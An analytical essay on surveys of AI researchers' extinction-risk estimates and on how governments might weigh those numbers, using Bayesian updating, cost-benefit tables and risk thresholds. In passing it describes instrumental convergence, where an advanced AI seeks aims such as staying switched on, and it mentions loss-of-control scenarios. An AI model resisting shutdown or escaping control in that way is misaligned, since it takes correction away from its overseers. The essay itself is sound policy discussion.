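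Shared errors don't affect this argument, because it is about what researchers believe, and their answers are direct evidence of that. In 2023 more than 1,500 of them put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more. Even if every researcher who ignored the survey invitation was unconcerned, that would be too many people to dismiss as a few eccentrics. But the answers can't show whether the beliefs are well founded, so they support Grace's call for investigation better than they support any particular law.

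Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to surveys that only show that some experts consider the risk significant, but they doubt that this requires percentages, since people interpret the same number in very different ways. Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the probability of extinction at only 15%, a figure that Narayanan and Kapoor consider about a thousand times too high for that label. They disagree with the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, but they would prefer experts to say in plain words that they are worried, as its signatories did.

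A survey of everyone who published at certain conferences can show how common a view is, within the limits set by non-response. An open letter can't, because people who disagree don't sign. The percentages that researchers give in a survey are useful here even if they are bad forecasts, because they distinguish researchers who can't quite rule out a disaster from those who think it as likely as not.

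### How far the survey should move a reader

Suppose a reader puts the chance that AI will cause extinction or a similar loss of human power at 1%, and then hears about the survey. She thinks researchers had a 60% chance of giving answers this worried if AI really is heading for such a disaster, and a 20% chance if it isn't. So she considers the result three times as likely if the danger is real.

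In 10,000 imaginary worlds that match her beliefs, AI leads to disaster in 100, and researchers are this worried in 60 of those. They are equally worried in 1,980 of the other 9,900. So 60 of the 2,040 worlds with worried researchers end in disaster, and her new estimate is 60/2,040, or about 2.9%. The general rule, called Bayes' rule, is to multiply the odds of disaster by the ratio of the two rates of worry, which here is 60% to 20%, or 3. Her odds were 1 to 99, and they become 3 to 99.

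| How many times as likely the survey result is if the danger is real | Reader starts at 0.1% | Reader starts at 1% | Reader starts at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 1.5 | 0.15% | 1.5% | 14% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 2.9% | 25% |
| 10 | 1% | 9% | 53% |

A reader who starts at 1% would move to the researchers' 10% on the survey alone only if she thought its result was 11 times as likely in a world where the danger is real as in one where it isn't. A reader who thinks the result is only 1.5 times as likely can take the survey seriously and still end up much closer to the superforecasters.

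The ratio depends on why researchers gave their answers. If they worry because of something they know about AI systems, such as how hard it is to predict what a trained system will do, they would worry less in a world where AI was harmless, and the ratio is high. If they write 5% whenever a question sounds serious and they don't know the answer, they would have written it in either world, and the ratio is close to 1. Surveying other fields would help distinguish these cases. If chemists gave a 5% chance that chemistry will cause human extinction, the same answer from AI researchers would be very weak evidence of danger.

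The reader should also avoid counting the same evidence twice. If she treated each of the 1,489 answers as independent and only 1.01 times as likely in a world where the danger is real as in one where it isn't, the combined ratio would be about 2.7 million, and she would be practically certain of disaster. Because the answers are correlated, it is safer to treat the whole survey as one piece of evidence. If she started at 1% because she had read about worried AI experts, her estimate already includes part of the survey's effect. She should also count the superforecasters' low numbers as evidence. If she thinks those are half as likely in a world where the danger is real, her combined ratio falls from 3 to 1.5.

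### What disagreement tells an outsider

Hanania asks what a non-expert should do with answers as scattered as those of December 2024, when the middle half ranged from 1% to 25%. His rule of thumb is that the public can probably trust experts when they have reached a consensus, and on this question they haven't.

He is right that nobody can simply defer to the field on the size of the risk, but he overstates the case when he concludes that researchers can't agree on anything. At least three-quarters of them gave a probability of 1% or more. According to Portfolio, 72% also wanted more or much more AI safety research. They were far more divided about how fast AI should develop over the next five years, with 34% preferring a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one.

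Disagreement can mean that the evidence is weak, or that many of the people asked haven't examined it. Field's results suggest the second explanation is at least partly true. His respondents included many NeurIPS authors, but 63% of the whole group had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the term. This is the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. The least worried respondents were the least familiar with such concepts, while the most worried knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning.

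Experts who are already worried about AI have more reason to read about AI safety, so a link between knowledge and worry doesn't show that reading makes them more worried. Field also recruited most of his safety researchers through an AI safety fellowship, so worry and knowledge were likely to appear together in his sample. A lack of knowledge also can't explain all the disagreement, because the superforecasters and AI experts in the XPT still disagreed after months of discussion.

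Field describes two opposing views, one of AI as a controllable tool and the other of AI as an uncontrollable agent. People who thought that catastrophic risks are overstated also tended to think that AI will have no goals of its own and that someone can always switch it off. If researchers were divided into two camps, their average estimate could be one that nobody holds. For example, if half of them said 1% and the other half 25%, the mean would be 13%, and an outsider would learn more by asking which camp has the better arguments. However, Field infers the camps from correlations between beliefs, and he would have found similar correlations if researchers were spread evenly between the two extremes. The two sides also have some common ground, since 43% of his respondents agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them,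 so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

Some of the disagreement may be about what governments will do rather than about AI. One reader of Hanania's article pointed out that some optimistic forecasts surely assume that governments will ban or restrict dangerous systems. Those low estimates can't be used to argue against regulation, because they depend on it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of May and June 2026, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union will restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

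A survey that publishes only percentages also leaves out people who think the risk can't be estimated. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the chance that advanced AI will cause human extinction, or a comparable and permanent loss of human control over the future, before 2050. According to Omni's summary of the results, *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology gave the highest answers, between 60% and 80%. Others thought the risk was low and the evidence for a catastrophe very weak, and a third group said that far too little is known to make an estimate.

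Counting the people who declined as optimists or pessimists would be wrong. Their view is close to that of Narayanan and Kapoor, but a median leaves it out. The three professors also work at the same university and may have influenced one another, so their answers are probably weaker evidence than three similar answers from people who had never met.

### Why so few call extinction their main worry

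O'Donovan and colleagues also asked researchers what one thing worried them most about AI. Of the 3,718 who wrote something, 3.4% mentioned existential risk. O'Donovan and colleagues see this as a corrective to the attention given to speculative dangers in AI safety, and they criticise the ESPAI for asking researchers to predict catastrophes at all.

The 3.4% is compatible with the ESPAI's median, because people can take a risk seriously without it being their main worry. O'Donovan and colleagues cite another survey, of 2,352 AI scientists, in which about 41% saw both high risks and high benefits in AI. People with such mixed views could easily worry most about misinformation and still give extinction a 10% chance.

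The figure also looks less small beside the other answers. Even the most common worry, malicious use, came up in only 10.6% of responses. O'Donovan and colleagues combine four categories to report that nearly 25% mentioned some kind of harmful or careless use. Combining existential risk with alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%) would similarly give up to 12%. Some malicious uses might also be catastrophic, and the ESPAI's general question covers those too.

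In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam describes sorting the thousands of responses by hand. She writes that their value lay in what they reveal about how the people closest to the technology see its risks, "not in their predictive power." Grace defends the ESPAI in much the same way, although her survey asks for probabilities, which Karanam's team deliberately avoided.

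## What a government can and cannot rest on such a number

A government can use an extinction probability to justify discussing the subject, funding research, setting a limit on the risk it tolerates, or restricting what companies and citizens may do. If the number is badly wrong, a debate about it wastes some committee time. A restriction could cost an industry hundreds of billions of dollars if the number is too high, and a decision not to restrict could do far more harm if it is too low. A rough guess may therefore be enough to justify a parliamentary hearing but not a ban.

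### How the numbers reached governments in September 2026

On 9 September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI will kill all humans within a decade above 10%. CBS News also quotes him as saying that Anthropic has no plan yet to "solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning to make a system smarter than people act as they intend. Financial Express reports that he later called the risk from today's models low. His figure is a forecast about systems that nobody has built, so it gives a legislator more reason to regulate the development of new models than the use of existing ones.

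Geoffrey Hinton, who called 10% "not unreasonable" that week, had given CNN a figure of 10% to 20% in August. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) quotes him as saying that anybody who gives such an estimate is "really just making a wild guess". People paid attention to his guess because of who he is, and that is nearly enough for a government deciding only whether to discuss the subject.

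A government may not need the percentage. Coxon gave none, and his warning had spread widely before Hubinger supplied one. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano spoke of a "meaningful risk" that people will irreversibly lose control of AI very soon. A legislator can understand that statement without knowing whether Christiano means 3% or 30%, but she would need to know before deciding how much to spend.

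When reporters asked President Donald Trump whether he had any concerns about AI leading to human extinction, he answered, "No, I don't have any" (Mason, 2026, *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction*). He said he was worried about losing to China, which he thought was about a year behind. He told another reporter, "We'll always have something to stop them" (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *‘It’s going to be fine’*). Three days later he accepted that the government could set guardrails, but said critics were bringing up "things that won't happen" (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump says ‘very negative forces’ raising exaggerated concerns over AI*).

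That is also a forecast, one that puts the probability close to zero, and Trump gave no more method for it than Hubinger did for 10%. Someone who rejects Hubinger's number because it has no reference class or theory behind it should be just as wary of a confident forecast near zero.

Other officials reacted differently. An industry source told the Los Angeles Times that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the Office of the National Cyber Director were the most worried in an administration that mostly wants to speed up AI. The British government told CBS News that it would go on testing the most advanced models and would keep its policy "grounded in the evidence". The Next Web's *Trump dismisses AI extinction fears as lab staff urge a slowdown* (2026) reports that the European Union called for global rules. Governments clearly noticed the warnings, but each government's response depended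 mostly on what it already thought about AI.

### Why a restriction needs a better reason

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for AI as Normal Technology contrasts extinction forecasts with odds on the Kentucky Derby. Someone who publishes Derby odds doesn't have to explain them, because nobody has to bet. But a government can force people to act on its forecast, so Narayanan and Kapoor insist that it explain the forecast.

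They base this on the liberal democratic principle that the state should not limit freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". John Rawls made a similar idea central to his political philosophy. By this standard, "researchers say 10%" isn't a good enough reason to ban the release of a model, because a developer can reasonably reject the 10% and point to the superforecasters' 0.38%.

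Narayanan and Kapoor direct this argument at governments. They don't object to companies or academics using extinction forecasts, because these groups don't force anyone to do anything. They also accept a weaker justification for measures with lower stakes, such as preparing for economic disruption. A hearing or a research grant would easily meet this lower standard.

Read strictly, though, the principle would keep a government from acting in many emergencies. In the first weeks of an epidemic, competent epidemiologists may differ tenfold about how many people will die, and a government that closes the schools acts on a belief that some of them reject. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that epidemiologists have past epidemics to compare with and that new case counts will correct the forecast within weeks. That difference is real, but it concerns the quality of the evidence and doesn't show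 that a government must wait until no reasonable person disagrees.

A government can also defend a restriction without mentioning an extinction probability. In July 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. According to CBS News, the bill would give Congress the power to shut down AI models that threaten the public. Its supporters can point to the hack, a real event that people can investigate whatever they believe about extinction.

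Such incidents are weaker support for the most restrictive proposals. The Los Angeles Times reports that Bernie Sanders's Senate bill to ban superintelligent AI also calls for international agreements to stop other countries from developing it. NDTV's *Could AI Development Finally Slow Down After Blue Sweep?* describes a bill by Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to pause data centre construction until Congress passes laws to protect the public from AI-related dangers. A hack of one company shows that developers can lose control of a test. To justify halting an industry, a legislator has to argue that much worse could follow, and people will then ask how likely that is.

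### One policy at two prices

Suppose a policy would cut the extinction probability by 1% of its size, for example from 5% to 4.95%. If extinction would kill 8 billion people and the government values each life at $1 million, the loss would be $8,000 trillion. The policy is then worth 1% of that loss, or $80 trillion, multiplied by the extinction probability.

| Extinction probability | Value of the policy | Net benefit if it costs $100 billion | Net benefit if it costs $1 trillion |
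|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% (superforecasters) | $304 billion | $204 billion | −$696 billion |
| 5% (researchers, 2023) | $4 trillion | $3.9 trillion | $3 trillion |
| 10% (researchers, 2024) | $8 trillion | $7.9 trillion | $7 trillion |

If the policy costs $100 billion, its benefits exceed its cost whenever the probability of extinction is above 0.125%. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% and the researchers' estimate of 5% are both above that threshold, so a government could adopt the policy without deciding which group to believe. If the policy costs $1 trillion, the threshold rises to 1.25%, which falls between the two estimates, so the government would have to decide.

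The 1% reduction was an assumption, and in practice it would be another guess.

| Reduction in the risk | Threshold at a cost of $100 billion | Threshold at a cost of $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of its size | 0.0125% | 0.125% |
| 1% | 0.125% | 1.25% |
| 0.1% | 1.25% | 12.5% |
| None, or the risk rises | Never pays | Never pays |

A tenfold error in the estimated risk reduction moves the threshold as much as a tenfold error in the price. If the policy removes only 0.1% of the risk, the trillion-dollar version isn't worth buying even at the researchers' estimate of 10%. Surveys rarely cover the size of this reduction, although the decision depends on it as much as on the extinction probability.

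Trump's argument about China is partly that the world may be hardly any safer if American companies stop and Chinese companies continue. Coxon disagrees with Trump about the danger, but he told NBC that without international coordination the United States risks "running the same race with China", as The Straits Times reports. Both therefore have a reason to doubt that a purely American restriction would remove much of the danger.

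### When the loss is so large that any probability will do

The example counted only people alive today. Some people who worry about extinction also count everyone who might have lived later. Suppose that is ten thousand trillion people, again valued at $1 million each. The trillion-dollar policy would then be worth its cost at any extinction probability above one in 100 million. The superforecasters' estimate is 380,000 times that, so their dispute with the researchers would no longer matter, and neither would almost any other evidence about AI.

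Narayanan and Kapoor compare this expected-value reasoning with Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument by the mathematician Blaise Pascal that it is rational to believe in God even if his existence is very unlikely, because the possible reward is infinite. They object that, by this reasoning, if the loss from extinction is vast enough, extinction risk should always be everyone's top priority, whatever the evidence. A government that reasons this way then has no way to dismiss a danger as too far-fetched to act on.

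Multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss also doesn't show clearly which policy is better. A restriction might itself have a one-in-100-million chance of causing extinction, for instance by leaving the most powerful systems to a reckless state. With a loss this large, that chance can cancel the restriction's whole benefit. Nobody can estimate to within a factor of a thousand how likely the restriction is to prevent extinction or to cause it.

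Still, a person who believes the risk is 0.38% or 5% doesn't need Pascal's reasoning to be worried. The table used a finite loss and ordinary multiplication, and a $100 billion policy passed at both estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a 1% risk to billions of lives would, taken at face value, call for drastic measures, possibly including a halt to AI development, but they argue that nobody should take the 1% at face value. So the comparison with Pascal is a good reason to be careful about counting future generations, but the case against acting on a 1% estimate depends on how little evidence supports it.

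### Why doing nothing is also a bet

Like the Bayesians, Katja Grace argues in AI Impacts' FAQ that governments can't avoid betting, whether they rush a technology or regulate it carefully. In the example, a government that refuses the trillion-dollar policy is betting that the probability is below 1.25%, that the policy removes less than 1% of the risk, or that a life is worth less than $1 million.

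Grace is right that inaction is not a neutral choice, but a government doesn't have to use the researchers' number to make its decision. It can also ask which assumptions would change that decision and look for evidence about them. Grace recommends something similar. She thinks people should treat the survey's figures as rough estimates, and that urgent, more thorough analysis is often a better response than acting on the exact numbers.

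Narayanan and Kapoor also rely on an uncertain prediction when they say that restrictions would raise the risk. Aryeh Englander, the reader who questioned their confidence in this, thought it unclear whether governments should restrict AI development, because nobody can be sure whether restrictions would raise or lower the risk.

Suppose a restriction has a 60% chance of cutting the extinction risk by 2% of its current level and a 40% chance of backfiring and raising it by 0.5% of that level. On average it cuts the risk by 1%, as in the example. If backfiring would raise the risk by 3%, the average is zero and the restriction isn't worth any money. If it would raise the risk by more than 3%, the restriction does harm on average, and the harm grows with the extinction probability. Someone who expects restrictions to backfire should therefore oppose them more strongly if the extinction probability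 is 10% than if it is 0.1%. The claim that restrictions backfire is one of the most important in the debate, so it needs at least as much support as anyone's extinction probability.

### The confidence behind a number

Two advisers can both estimate a 2% risk but hold that estimate with different confidence, which can give a government reason to act differently. Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser separate a probability from an analyst's confidence in it. That confidence depends on the quality of the evidence, the range of reasonable opinion, and how much the estimate could change with new information. A government deciding whether to wait most needs to know how likely such a change is.

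Suppose the government is considering the trillion-dollar policy, and nothing anyone could learn in the next year would change the first adviser's estimate of 2%. At that risk the policy is worth $1.6 trillion, so the government gains $600 billion by adopting it now. The second adviser's estimate also averages 2%, but he expects a year of research to show that the risk is either 0.2% or 3.8%, with equal chances. By waiting for that research, the government can drop the policy if the risk is 0.2%, and gain about $2 trillion by adopting it if the risk is 3.8%. The expected gain from waiting is a little over $1 trillion, which is $420 billion more than from acting now.

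The research and the delay together should cost the government no more than that difference. This is the best argument for using extinction probabilities to justify research funding, because it gets stronger the less reliable the probabilities are, as long as researchers can improve them. The grants are also cheap compared with a restriction, and most respondents to the 2024 survey wanted more safety research.

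A government may not learn much by waiting, though. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration of 2023 expected to hold almost the same estimate in 2030 whatever happened, so in their view a few years' wait would add little information. The expert panel of 2026 put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 five times higher if AI progress up to 2030 is rapid than if it is slow, so its members expect to learn a good deal. Delay can also be harmful, because if Hubinger's ten-year forecast is right, a government that waits until 2030 will have used up more than a third of those ten years.

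### Setting a limit before asking for a number

Regulators of dangerous industries often use a limit on tolerable risk and require operators to reduce any risk above it. An extinction probability could be compared with such a limit, but someone who has already heard the estimate can easily choose a limit that gives the outcome they want. If the estimate is 5%, a supporter of restrictions can call anything above 1% intolerable, while an opponent can say that governments routinely live with 10%.

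A government can prevent this by setting its limit before it asks anyone for a probability. It could calculate the limit from the policy's cost and how much risk the policy removes, as in the example. Then it only needs to ask experts whether they think the risk is above the limit, which is easier to answer than exactly how high the risk is. The next table applies three limits from the example to existing forecasts. Its ranges are wide because they come from published percentiles. For the tournament, Narayanan and Kapoor report that the middle half of the AI experts gave probabilities between 0.25% and 12%, and that three-quarters of the superforecasters gave 1% or less.

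| Limit | Researchers above it (ESPAI, 2024) | AI experts above it (XPT, 2022) | Superforecasters above it (XPT, 2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125% | At least 75% | At least 75% | At least 50% |
| 1.25% | 51–75% | 50–75% | At most 25% |
| 12.5% | 26–51% | At most 25% | At most 25% |

At the lowest limit, at least half of every group falls on the same side of it, so their exact figures don't matter. At a limit of 1.25%, the government still has to choose between the researchers and the superforecasters. Setting the limit first can't settle that disagreement, but it lets the government see which policies depend on it. The researchers' estimates also include permanent disempowerment, which the example doesn't assign a value to, so some of those estimates might fall below the limit if they covered extinction alone.

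The Institute for Security and Technology surveyed people who work on national security. Its summary, *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, reports that 61% of respondents thought the probability of an AI catastrophe was at or above the threshold they would set for continuing to push for American leadership in AI. This result is more useful for a decision than a median probability would be, because one respondent may worry at 2% and another only at 30%. But the respondents chose their own thresholds, and a government would have to agree on a single one.

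*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland, surveyed 272 AI experts in late 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously in several rounds and see each other's reasons before revising their answers. The experts estimated how much harm each of 24 risks would do by 2030. They gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if governments and companies take no additional measures. Five remained above 10% if governments and companies make "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts.

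Saeri and colleagues write that many risk management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable, and that this would probably trigger mandatory measures. They are more careful in a footnote, where they call 10% a descriptive reference level for comparing the risks, "not an objective threshold", and describe the estimates as expert belief, not as calibrated frequencies.

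The study's definition of catastrophe also includes outcomes much less severe than extinction. An outcome qualifies if it kills more than a million people, costs more than $100 billion or does comparable damage to something like democracy. The Chernobyl disaster would qualify on its cost alone. The study's highest figure, 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, therefore can't be compared directly with Hubinger's 10%, which is for human extinction.

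Saeri and colleagues say these estimates agree with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", which is good agreement for many purposes but not for comparing a risk with a fixed limit. With the pragmatic measures in place, the experts put the risk from dangerous capabilities at 12%, just above the limit. If that is ten times too high, the real figure is 1.2%, and the regulator has no reason to act under the rule.

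The difference between the two scenarios may be more useful than the risk estimate in either one. The experts thought pragmatic measures would lower the risk from dangerous capabilities from 21.5% to 12%, a cut of almost half. In the worked example, a 1% cut was enough to justify spending $100 billion at the superforecasters' estimate. If governments could cut the risk of extinction by about half, a trillion-dollar policy would be worth its cost at any extinction probability above about 0.03%. However, Saeri and colleagues deliberately left the measures vague and acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies, so a minister couldn't use the study to find out which law would produce the improvement. The disasters the experts rated were also milder than extinction and may be easier to prevent.

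### Measures that help whatever the risk is

Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to adopt policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and are helpful on balance "even if the risk is negligible". They also want governments to respond faster to new evidence. Their 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, expands on this advice. It mainly recommends resilience, which means improving society's ability to withstand and recover from accidents and misuse. They prefer this to keeping powerful AI in a few hands, because they think a world that depends on a few systems and companies is more vulnerable. They also recommend that governments fund research on risks and collect evidence about how people use AI and how it fails.

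California's governor signed two laws on AI auditing in September 2026. The Los Angeles Times reports that one sets up a framework for independent organisations to check whether AI systems comply with state law, and that the other creates a registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. An auditor who finds that a model leaks medical records or helps criminals break into banks has done something useful even if no AI could ever threaten humanity, so a government can defend such a law to someone who puts the extinction probability at zero.

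Englander accepted this test but asked for a second one, that a policy should also help on balance if the risk is high. An audit law probably passes. But a policy can pass both tests and still be far too small. If the risk is 10% and audits remove a hundredth of it, 9.9% remains. A government that adopted only measures with other benefits could avoid the argument about probabilities and still leave nearly all of the danger in place.

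The test also rules out every measure whose only purpose is to prevent a disaster. A smoke alarm does nothing for a family whose house can't burn, so a family that followed the test would never buy one. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that fire departments record how many houses burn, and that nobody has such records for AI. The reply is fair, but it depends on the quality of the evidence, which the test was supposed to make less important.

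Some proposals try to keep options open instead. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the American government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The government would then not have to invent the tools during a crisis if the danger proved serious, and would have lost only the money spent on them if it proved negligible. Strictly, the proposal still fails Narayanan and Kapoor's test, but only because of what the tools cost. A company might still object that a government with these tools will be tempted to use them. That objection is about trust in governments, and estimates of AI risk can't settle it.

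### Why researchers with similar numbers want different policies

The 2024 respondents' answers suggest that an extinction probability does not determine the right policy. If it did, researchers who gave high ones should at least agree on the direction, but 34% of respondents favored faster development, 29% the current pace and 34% slower development. Portfolio reports that the share choosing "much slower" had risen from 5% to 9%.

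In the same survey, 51% gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment. Even if everyone who preferred a slower pace was in that group, about a third of the group would not have chosen it. Their answers can still be consistent, since someone may think that AI will cure enough diseases to justify a 10% risk, that a slowdown would only let less careful companies take the lead, or that slower progress would not change the risk.

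Other surveys also find researchers divided. Tech Brew (2025) reports that four in ten researchers in one survey rejected developing AI as quickly as possible, while 29% supported it. A person can reject "as quickly as possible" and still be content with today's speed, so this is weaker evidence of support for a slowdown than it looks.

Support for slowing down looks stronger in an October 2026 survey by the news site Cybernews. According to Playtech's Romanian report, *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 39.2% of the researchers wanted slower development of the most advanced systems and 15.7% wanted a temporary pause, about 55% in total, while 25.5% wanted to keep the current pace. Sandle (2026), in the November article *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, apparently describes the same survey and also reports that more than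 half favoured slowing or stopping.

Opinion may have changed since December 2024, because these researchers answered after the hacking incidents of the summer. But only 103 people took part. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, and researchers who worry about AI may have been more likely to respond. The questions also differed. Cybernews asked what should happen to the most advanced systems and offered a pause as an option, while AI Impacts asked about the speed of AI as a whole.

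Almost half of the Cybernews respondents (48.5%) expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, although 64% found it at least somewhat plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Asked to name the greatest danger of the next ten years, 37.9% chose misuse by people, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and 20.4% chose AI systems that pursue goals their designers didn't intend. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 1% can therefore want slower development because of cyberattacks, while a colleague who puts it at 10% wants faster development.
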